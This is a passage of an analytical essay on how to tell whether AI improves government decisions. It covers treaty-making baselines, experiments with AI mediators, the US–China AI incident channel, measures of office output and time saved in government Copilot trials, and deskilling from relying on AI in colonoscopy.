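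The starting dates are those of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the first paper to warn that CFCs (gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans) could destroy ozone, the creation of a United Nations working group on the high seas, and the World Health Organization's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency.

These agreements took between eight months and more than eighteen years to reach, so their average would be a useless baseline. Only two governments had to agree to the hotline, so it is a fair comparison for a new emergency line but not for a treaty among nearly 200 countries.

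The starting date matters as much as the choice of case. The Montreal Protocol took thirteen years from the first warning, but only 28 months from May 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. An evaluator should count from when the science is settled to find out whether AI speeds up negotiation, or from the first warning to find out whether it speeds up the science as well.

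The date when negotiators finish a treaty can also mislead. The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without an annex on how countries will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Negotiators finished the main text sooner by postponing this subject, which was one of the hardest. Countries can't sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The high seas treaty is already in force, but only a conference of its members can create protected areas under it, and the treaty gives them a year to hold the first conference.

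Compliance needs an outside check because governments report on themselves. Members of the Montreal Protocol were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a banned gas, when *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) showed from air measurements that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40–60% of the rise to that region, and emissions later fell. An evaluator relying on official reports would have seen near-perfect compliance throughout, while one counting known violations would have concluded that the treaty became less effective in 2018, when its monitoring was working well.

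A treaty's effect on behaviour is the hardest to estimate, even for the Montreal Protocol, which many people consider the most successful environmental treaty. Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year and found that it lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. But governments might have acted without a treaty. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, argue that the first cuts in CFCs went further than the treaty required and were consistent with countries following their own interests. Their argument covers only the late 1980s, and the treaty later became much stricter. Still, its estimated effect could be very large or fairly small, depending on which counterfactual the evaluator accepts.

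### Why signatures and compliance mislead

Suppose twelve wheat exporters sign an agreement to give 30 days' notice before restricting exports. Over the next five years they impose ten restrictions and give the required notice for nine, so compliance is 90%. If they had given the same notice for eight of ten restrictions in the previous five years, the agreement may have changed only one case. Ministers could truthfully announce twelve signatures and 90% compliance even though importers were little better off.

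*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states comply easily with treaties because they mostly sign ones that ask little of them. The paper was a reply to Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states usually keep their agreements. The Chayeses thought that violations came mostly from unclear wording, lack of capacity or lack of time, and that help worked better than punishment. The paper defines the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

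Suppose the notice agreement is worth 10 million a year to each wheat exporter, and an exporter that breaks it once gains 5 million. If the others respond by suspending the agreement for a year, the exporter that broke it loses more than it gains. An agreement never to restrict exports might be worth 30 million a year to each, but a country with a bad harvest could gain 100 million by keeping its wheat at home. To deter that country, the others would have to suspend the agreement for more than three years. If they won't do that, they will probably settle for the notice agreement and comply with it.

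One reply is that shallow agreements can become deep. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and within five years its members had agreed to phase them out. An evaluator who dismissed it as shallow at the start would have judged too soon. Another reply is that some useful agreements involve little temptation to cheat. Once two countries' air traffic controllers have agreed on a radio frequency, neither gains by using another.

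A third reply is that signing may itself change what states do. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) found that countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) objected that the countries that signed were those already inclined to comply, and found that allowing for this removed much of the apparent effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) compared signers with otherwise similar countries in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* and still found an effect. The researchers disagreed even with decades of yearly data from many countries on a single promise, which is far more than anyone will have on an AI agreement for a long time.

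The broadest evidence supports the sceptics. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make the latter more effective, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues.

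The other treaties may still have had effects that these results don't show. These studies usually compare members with non-members, so they tend to miss benefits that reach both. If a treaty persuades manufacturers to stop making a chemical, countries that never signed will stop using it too. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are also hard to include. And states often negotiate about problems that are getting worse, so a treaty that slowed the damage can look like a failure. Evaluators should still start by expecting a new security treaty without enforcement to change little, and ask for strong evidence before crediting AI with making the world safer through one.

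### Experiments with AI mediators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI mediation, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the statement that won this simulated vote, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

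That preference is modest, and the human mediators were other participants without professional training. Participants also give up nothing by endorsing a statement. A mediator can win everyone's approval with a statement that commits nobody to anything, just as negotiators can win signatures with a shallow treaty.

A later experiment from the same company had real money at stake. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide donations among charities. In each of three rounds, members proposed a split, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, and proposed a split again. The main test, with 225 groups, compared two AI facilitators with no facilitator. One summarised the discussion, while the other asked questions when, for example, the group seemed to agree too quickly.

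Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but participants clearly preferred having one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although people's turns were divided about as unequally as before. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than the three people combined (186 against 128).

The facilitators also changed how the money was allocated. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. In a 10 billion climate fund, a 5.5-point shift would move 550 million. An evaluator who measured only how far delegations agreed, or how much they liked the process, would miss this shift. If a company in one of the negotiating countries had built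 the facilitator, the other countries would want to know.

One reason for caution is that the researchers hadn't planned the analysis of individual charities in advance. Another is that the groups agreed so well by themselves that the facilitators had little room to help. The typical score was already 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. The experiment also rewarded agreement by giving more influence over the final donations to groups that agreed more. Delegations that start far apart might gain more from a facilitator.

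AI might also help the losing side accept a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 181 online workers and three policies, including a $30 minimum wage. An AI interviewer had recorded people talking about their lives and views. Some participants could then explore a chart of where everyone stood and listen to clips from people on different sides. All participants saw decisions that went against their preferences, but those who used the chart trusted the process more, understood others better and considered the decisions more legitimate. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with people they disagreed with.

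Acceptance would matter for a treaty, since a country that feels cheated may refuse to ratify it. But a tool that helps people accept a good compromise might help them accept a bad one just as effectively, so an evaluator has to score the quality of the decision separately.

These experiments probably make the AI mediator look more effective than it would be between states, because the participants are volunteers. Volunteers speak for themselves, while a diplomat follows instructions and has to bring back something that a parliament will ratify. A government may also exaggerate its objections to get a better deal, which volunteers have little reason to do. A system that revises its text in response to criticism would then favor whichever government complained most. Volunteers also leave after an hour and never have to carry out what they agreed. They are more like the members of a citizens'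 assembly advising one government, or perhaps junior officials tidying up a draft.

No one appears to have published a randomised trial of AI mediation with working diplomats. One would be feasible, because diplomatic academies already run mock negotiations. Each delegation could get a secret sheet showing how many points each issue is worth to it. Suppose inspections are worth 70 points to one side and 30 to the other, and payments are worth 30 and 70. If they split both issues evenly, each side gets 50 points. If each gets its way on the issue it values more, each gets 70, a combined gain of 40. An evaluator could randomly assign an AI mediator to half of the pairs and compare how much of that gain pairs achieve with and without one. Instructing some delegations to bluff would test whether the mediator still helps when the parties mislead it.

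### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the talks to 2023, when Xi Jinping and American leaders discussed an emergency line. A meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. People who attended said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as a theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American export controls. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in talks until spring 2026.

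Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model able to break into computer systems, had revived the idea. Both governments agreed to a dialogue during Donald Trump's visit to China in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They held the first one in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI therefore probably contributed to the agreement by frightening both governments. An evaluator who looked only for a link between AI progress and new agreements would mistake this for AI helping governments to negotiate.

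To credit AI assistance with part of the result, an evaluator would need to observe most of the following:

- Records show that negotiators consulted an AI system about a particular question before their position on it changed.
- A passage in the agreement, such as the definition of a serious incident, can be traced to that advice and not to instructions from a capital.
- The same delegations did worse on similar questions that they handled without AI.
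- The channel works, which means that both sides answer test messages and report real incidents through it.
- A government that receives a report acts sooner than it would have if it had found out some other way.

The last two observations would show that the channel is useful, but only the first three connect it to AI assistance. Published accounts of the talks don't mention negotiators using AI. Some probably did, since officials everywhere use chatbots. But the announcement is about as likely whether or not AI helped them, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it did.

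The channel has barely passed the agreement stage. The September announcement gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would trigger it or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. The Moscow–Washington hotline was working 71 days after the two governments agreed on it. At that pace, the new channel would have opened on 5 December 2026.

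VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on what the channel still lacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then need a shared threshold and technical staff to run the channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), adds reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. An evaluator can check all of these, except perhaps the threshold, without access to secret talks.

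The Medicare breach in Australia shows why company reporting comes first. The long delay came before OpenAI told the Australian government, so a faster line between governments would not have shortened it. Whether a breach leads to a notice also depends on the threshold. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Australian one would count under the first rule but probably not the second. A year without notices could therefore mean that nothing happened, that the threshold was high, or that someone failed to report an incident.

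Even when a channel exists, one side may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The evaluator should record how quickly each side answers during disputes as well as in quiet months.

Developments since September have been mixed. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next dialogue was set for 27 November, but no results appear to have been published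 by the start of December.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and, in the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first promise might rule out fully automatic air defence, but the second would not. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention the military. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone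 would monitor it.

This looks like a shallow agreement in the terms of Downs and colleagues. Neither country is likely to want a machine to start a major war by itself, so both could comply without changing any plans. The agreement could become deeper if the two governments specified which decisions a person must make and how long that person must have to make them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. A rule that guaranteed time for human judgement would require it to give up some of that speed, so compliance would be better evidence of coordination.

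Expectations should also be modest because the rivalry limits what any adviser could achieve. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the agreement would have been nearly the same with excellent AI advice as with none, so the case can't show whether such advice helps.

### Indicators that could change sooner

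Some parts of negotiation happen often enough to measure within a year or two. One possible indicator is the number of disputes over facts. Before a round of talks, each delegation would mark the claims it rejects on a shared list, such as claims about how many ships fish in a protected area or whether a particular model took part in a cyberattack. It would mark the list again after both sides had used the same AI system to examine the evidence. Earlier rounds without the system would provide the baseline.

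A fall in disputes could mean that both delegations have accepted the same error, so independent experts should check a sample of the claims that the delegations now agree on. Governments also dispute facts they privately accept, because admitting them would weaken their position. An AI system might therefore convince every official of a fact without reducing the number of recorded disputes. Two countries can also agree on how many fish are left and still disagree over who gets to catch them.

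Drafting speed is easier to measure. Negotiators put words they haven't agreed on in square brackets, and many UN bodies publish successive drafts, so an evaluator can track how many brackets remain after each day of talks. Suppose negotiators with an AI drafting assistant cut a draft from 400 brackets to 40 in ten days, while a similar earlier negotiation took twenty-five. That is much faster, but the 40 remaining brackets may contain every obligation that costs anyone money. The delegations may also have removed some of the others by making the text vaguer or, as with the Pandemic Agreement, by moving a difficult subject to a later annex. The evaluator should therefore ask experts who don't know which text had AI assistance to judge how far each one would require governments to change their plans.

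Cheaper verification may be the most useful of these indicators, because it could make deeper agreements possible. States are more willing to enter agreements that others might be tempted to break if they can detect cheating. Suppose inspectors need to check 1,000 sites, ten of which break the rules. At 10,000 per visit, inspecting every site costs 10 million. An AI system screens satellite images of all the sites for 500,000 and flags 60, including eight of the ten violators. Visiting those 60 costs another 600,000, bringing the total to 1.1 million. The cost of each violation found falls from 1 million to about 140,000.

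The saving is worth less if the two missed sites are the most important. Governments that want to cheat will learn what the images don't show and move the work indoors, so the share of violations found could fall every year while the cost per site stays low. Inspectors could test for this by having a cooperating country hide some mock violations. The accused government also has to accept the evidence, and may refuse if a rival's AI system produced it. The measurements of CFC-11 were persuasive partly because scientists from several countries could repeat them.

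## Telling better decisions from more output

An office's output includes briefs, meeting summaries and computer code. AI can raise every count of this output without changing decisions or outcomes, because someone still has to read a brief, believe it and act on it, and writing briefs faster doesn't give the reader more time.

### A hundred briefs or two hundred

Suppose a policy office writes 100 briefs a year and ministers have time to read 50, which they choose more or less at random. Half of the briefs concern a decision that is still open, and 60% contain sound analysis. If a brief improves a decision only when ministers read it, the decision is still open and the analysis is sound, the office improves 50 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15 decisions a year.

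AI then halves the time it takes to write a brief. The office can write 200 briefs, or it can keep writing 100 and spend the spare time checking them or finding out which decisions ministers are about to make.

| Use of the time saved | Briefs written | Briefs read | On an open decision | Sound | Decisions improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 50% | 60% | 15 |
| More briefs | 200 | 50 | 50% | 60% | 15 |
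| Checking | 100 | 50 | 50% | 80% | 20 |
| Choosing better questions | 100 | 50 | 70% | 60% | 21 |

Doubling the number of briefs doesn't help, because ministers were already reading as many as they could. It also raises the number of unsound briefs in circulation from 40 to 80. These figures are invented, and different ones could change whether checking briefs or choosing questions helps more. For example, an office whose briefs were nearly all sound would gain little from checking.

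More briefs would help if someone picked out the best ones. Of the original 100, 30 are sound and about an open decision, and of 200, 60 are. Perfect selection could therefore give ministers 30 useful briefs from the 100 and 50 from the 200. But a private secretary would have to read all 200 and recognise bad analysis that the people who wrote them had missed. An AI system could do the reading, although it might overlook the same mistakes as the one that drafted the briefs.

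### What happened in software

Software development shows how a gain shrinks on its way to the user, because most stages leave a dated public record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. This is the combined effect of all three about six months after adoption:

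| Stage | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

So commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. An evaluator who counted lines of code would have reported a seventeenfold improvement.

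Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. If output at one stage is multiplied by A and people put in the same effort as before, their estimates imply that output at the next stage is multiplied by:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

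Autocomplete alone multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For files, the formula gives 1.54, and the measured value was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09 for releases, and the measured value was 1.10. However large A becomes, the formula never gives more than 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage by only 59%. In the extreme case of the ministers with time for 50 briefs, the limit is 1, meaning no increase.

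The researchers chose two parameters to match five results, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks, and they call the model highly stylised. The newer agents also did better than the formula predicted at several of the middle stages, probably because they do some of the later work themselves, so the gap between code and releases may narrow. Some of the measured increase may come from developers adopting a tool just as they start a busy project. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, also made 23% more commits, and Demirer and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit on this bias.

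The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and neither did downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues also argue from this that the extra apps have not given people a better choice, but the increase is not enough to establish that. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third.

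They can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users never come across them. Similarly, a ministry's extra briefs could be bad, or they could be good but unread. Checking would help with bad briefs, but good briefs that go unread need a better way to reach the minister.

Governments can use the evidence from software to decide where to look for a bottleneck, but not to predict how large the loss will be. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields, and the estimates exclude software that organisations build for their own use, which is closer to what a ministry does. Downloads are also a poor model for policy advice, since a brief with one reader can change a national budget. The loss in government could be smaller than in software if AI also helps ministers absorb what they receive, or larger because a cabinet has a fixed number of hours, while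 a popular app can serve a million people.

### What company surveys add

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a similar gap in business. They surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, the share whose employers used AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of all respondents who credited AI with any of their employer's earnings stayed at 37%.

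This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two results describe different groups. People at large companies made up only about 37% of respondents whose company size is known, so a 13-point rise among them adds less than 5 points to the whole sample. If a third of the companies that had newly scaled up agents began to earn something from them, the share of respondents reporting any earnings from AI would rise by less than 2 points. Chance alone could move that share by about 3 points between two surveys of this size. A company that already earned something from AI and then doubled it would also give the same answer in both years. The share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its impact significant stayed at about 6%, so widespread large gains are unlikely, but the surveys could have missed many small ones.

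Individuals were much more positive. Among respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive and about half said it helped them make better decisions, but nobody checked those decisions. A company can at least compare such answers with its accounts, but a ministry has no profit figure to check a favourable staff survey against.

### How governments measure their own AI use

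Most official evaluations ask staff how much time they have saved. The World Bank went further and ran a randomised trial of AVA, an AI system that answers policy questions from more than 4,000 of the bank's reports. AVA cites the page it relies on and gives no answer when the reports don't support one. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) associates sustained use with a saving of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week.

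That figure doesn't come from the randomised comparison. It comes from surveys that asked people how many hours AI tools of any kind had saved them in the past week, and it compares users who returned to AVA with users who tried it once. The published regression gives these averages, each running from a low to a high estimate:

| Users | Hours saved, before AVA | Hours saved, at the end |
|---|---|---|
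| Used AVA once | 4.9 to 9.0 | 2.2 to 4.2 |
| Returned to AVA | 5.5 to 9.7 | 4.6 to 8.1 |

Both groups reported saving less time at the end than at the start. The headline figure matches the gap between the groups at the end, but part of that gap existed before anyone had AVA. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 1.8 to 3.3 hours, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the remaining difference may not be due to AVA, because people whose work suited it were more likely to come back.

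In the randomised comparison, 2,212 people could use AVA immediately and 552 had to wait. Those with access reported saving 0.6 to 0.8 fewer hours than those without, a difference that could be due to chance, and AI had not helped them produce more. This doesn't show that AVA is useless, because only 11% of the first group and 22% of the second completed the final survey, and those who did may be unusual. Most people on the waiting list were also using other AI services, so the trial mainly compared AVA with ordinary chatbots, and it didn't measure anyone's decisions.

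British departments have reported larger trials with weaker designs. In late 2024, 20,000 officials received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) puts the average saving at 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Staff chose from ranges such as "more than an hour", and the evaluators averaged the midpoints. The trial had no comparison group. 7,115 people answered the survey, and if everyone else saved nothing, which is the worst case, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes a day.

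The average is also of little use for judging policy work. Policy teams found that Copilot handled nuance and sources with conflicting opinions poorly, and both are common in advice to ministers. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved 19 minutes a day in a trial with 3,549 staff, 73% of whom said the quality of their work had improved. Like the 26 minutes, these results don't show what the department did with the time.

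A smaller study took more care over what counts as a saving. The Department for Business and Trade, in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysed 300 diaries in which staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without. If someone didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. These are the average hours saved per task:

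| Task | As reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment removed three quarters of the apparent saving for editing. Much of the remaining activity was work that nobody would otherwise have done. The adjustment may be too harsh, though, because extra work can be useful. An official who uses Copilot to check a calculation that would otherwise have gone unchecked spends more time but may prevent a bad decision.

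The department also watched eleven people do short tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 minutes without it. They also made slides almost eight minutes faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. Eleven people are far too few to settle anything, but the slides show how measuring only time can miss a loss of quality.

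Britain's AI Exemplars programme, a set of projects testing AI in public services, has so far published mostly counts. According to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service and helped hospitals process millions of scans, with shorter waits for results. It acknowledges that teams struggled to show value early on. The meeting count doesn't show whether probation officers spent the time they saved with offenders or on more paperwork.

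Time saved is not one of the four links between an AI system and a result (capability, uptake, decision and outcome), so most of these evaluations say little about any of them:

| Evaluation | Main measure | Link measured |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | Hours saved and work produced, from surveys | None, apart from users' opinions of its accuracy |
| Cross-government Copilot trial | Minutes saved, from a survey | None |
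| Work and Pensions Copilot trial | Minutes saved and quality, from staff reports | Capability, as judged by users |
| Business and Trade Copilot pilot | Hours saved, from diaries, and blind scores | Capability, for eleven people |
| AI Exemplars, probation | Meetings summarised | None |
| AI Exemplars, hospital scans | Waiting time for results | Speed of uptake, if doctors read the results when they arrive |

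None of them measured a decision or its outcome. Most were early trials, and it is reasonable for a department to test whether staff can use a tool before studying its effect on policy. But saving 26 minutes a day is not evidence of better government, because staff could save that time without any decision changing.

### Four tests

One way to separate quality from quantity is to hold the time fixed. Officials with and without AI would get the same five hours to write one brief, and graders who don't know which briefs used AI would score them and count the errors. Anyone who finished early would have to go back and check their work. People with AI finished sooner in three of the four Business and Trade tasks and in the Central Bank of Ireland's trial of document work, so those results don't separate quality from speed. A fixed-time test would show whether the Copilot users, given the extra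 eight minutes, would correct their slides or fail to notice anything wrong.

Alternatively, the evaluator can have two groups of similar offices, one with AI and one without, send ministers the same number of briefs, so that the offices with AI can't do better just by producing more. The evaluator would then compare outcomes, such as how many of the resulting decisions the government reversed within two years. This test would take a long time, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reversals from 32% to 24%, the evaluator would need nearly 500 decisions from each group. The test would also miss a benefit of AI if the offices had been leaving important questions unanswered, because the extra briefs would then be worth having. Ministers could list those questions beforehand, and the evaluator could count how many the offices answered in time.

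A third test is to count the faulty briefs that people find later and divide by the number they read, since they can't find errors in briefs they haven't read. Suppose an office wrote 100 briefs last year and 200 this year with AI, and ministers and their staff read 50 each year. If they found 10 faulty briefs last year and 12 this year, the error rate among the briefs they read rose from 20% to 24%. Dividing by all the briefs written would make the rate appear to fall from 10% to 6%. A fairer method is to draw a random sample of all the briefs from each year and have checkers spend the same time on each one.

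Finally, the evaluator can track how officials used the time they saved. If ten officials each report saving 26 minutes a day, the total is nearly 22 hours a week. Suppose the office's records show two more hours of checking and no additional briefs or research. The other 20 hours were either spent on something else or never saved. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they had used the time for strategic work, training or a lunchtime walk. A walk may benefit the official, but it isn't evidence of better policy. The department found no robust evidence that the savings had made it more productive, although it had collected little data on the question. Calendars and document histories would be better records than memory, particularly when the savings come a few minutes at a time.

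### When speed is competence

The argument for counting speed is that correct advice can't help if it arrives too late. If a supplier restricts wheat exports in May, a correct analysis of those exports is no use to the minister in June. An office that can deliver the same analysis in April has become more competent, even if the analysis itself is no better.

In most cases, it is enough to count only the analyses that are sound and arrive while the decision is still open. Suppose an office produces 40 analyses a year, and AI makes it faster but lowers the share that are sound from 90% to 80%.

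| Office | On time without AI | Useful without AI | On time with AI | Useful with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight deadlines | 20 | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| Comfortable deadlines | 40 | 36 | 40 | 32 |

An office with tight deadlines gains six useful analyses, because the faster work more than makes up for the extra errors. An office with comfortable deadlines doesn't benefit from finishing early, so the extra errors leave it with four fewer useful analyses. Both offices could report the same time savings. To apply the rule, the evaluator has to record when each decision closed as well as when each analysis arrived, which few offices do.

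Some decisions have no single deadline, but every day of delay does harm, as during an outbreak or while a patient waits for a cancer scan. Deciding faster is then valuable in itself, provided that the next step also happens sooner.

Slow steps in a process may also improve decisions. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, warns of an "efficiency trap" in which governments use AI only to do what they already do, but faster and more cheaply. It recommends first asking what a process is for. It also points out that the Cabinet's "write round", in which ministers read other departments' proposals, often catches flawed policies, though it can look like a bureaucratic hurdle. In 2018 and 2019, a plan to extend the charge on plastic bags initially left out small retailers, and the mistake was corrected in the write round. An AI system that cleared proposals in an hour would have scored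 better on speed but might have missed that mistake. Before shortening such a step, an evaluator could use several years of records to count how many proposals changed during it and judge how much the changes mattered. Even a low count wouldn't prove that the step is useless, because departments may prepare their proposals more carefully when they know that other ministers will read them.

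## Telling better decisions from heavier reliance on AI

Heavy use of AI is not a fault in itself. Officials rely on calculators for sums and on maps for directions, and nobody thinks their ministries are worse for it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that everybody depends on scientists, journalists and other experts, because no one has time to master every subject. An evaluator who penalized heavy use would give the worst marks to the offices that make the most of a good tool.

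### When reliance is warranted

Reliance on a tool is warranted when its output is reliable and someone would catch its failures. A calculator easily meets both conditions. It almost never gets a sum wrong, and an official who expects a bill of about 500 will question one of 50,000. A phone map is wrong more often, but a driver can see when a road is closed. A forecast that a wheat supplier will restrict exports is harder to rely on safely. A bad forecast looks like a good one until months later, and other ministries can't point out the mistake if they use the same system.

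Relying on unchecked AI advice can look safer than it is when decisions are scored only in normal years. Suppose an AI system's advice on wheat purchases is wrong 5% of the time in a normal year and 40% of the time in a bad one, for example when a war has changed how exporters behave. One office accepts all the advice, while another checks it, correcting 60% of the errors but wrongly rejecting 5% of the sound recommendations. The office that accepts everything makes fewer wrong decisions in the normal year (5% against 6.75%) but about twice as many in the bad one (40% against 19%).

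| Office | Wrong decisions in a normal year | Wrong decisions in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 5% | 40% |
| Checks the advice | 6.75% | 19% |

The office that accepts everything does better in every normal year. If more than about one year in thirteen is bad, the office that checks does better in the long run. But even if one year in ten is bad, a five-year evaluation has a 59% chance of including no bad year and so favouring the wrong office. Evaluators can't wait for a bad year, so the tests below are meant to show in advance what would happen in one.

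### Taking the AI away

The most direct test is to switch the system off once staff are used to it and measure how well they do without it. The evaluator does this on randomly chosen days and compares the scores with those for the same kind of work before the system was introduced.

Most of the field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and afterwards they used it on some days and not on others.

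In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such fall in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it in the trial. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

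| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures show why the earlier baseline matters. Comparing days with and without AI in the same months suggests that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the system was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had also grown used to having it.

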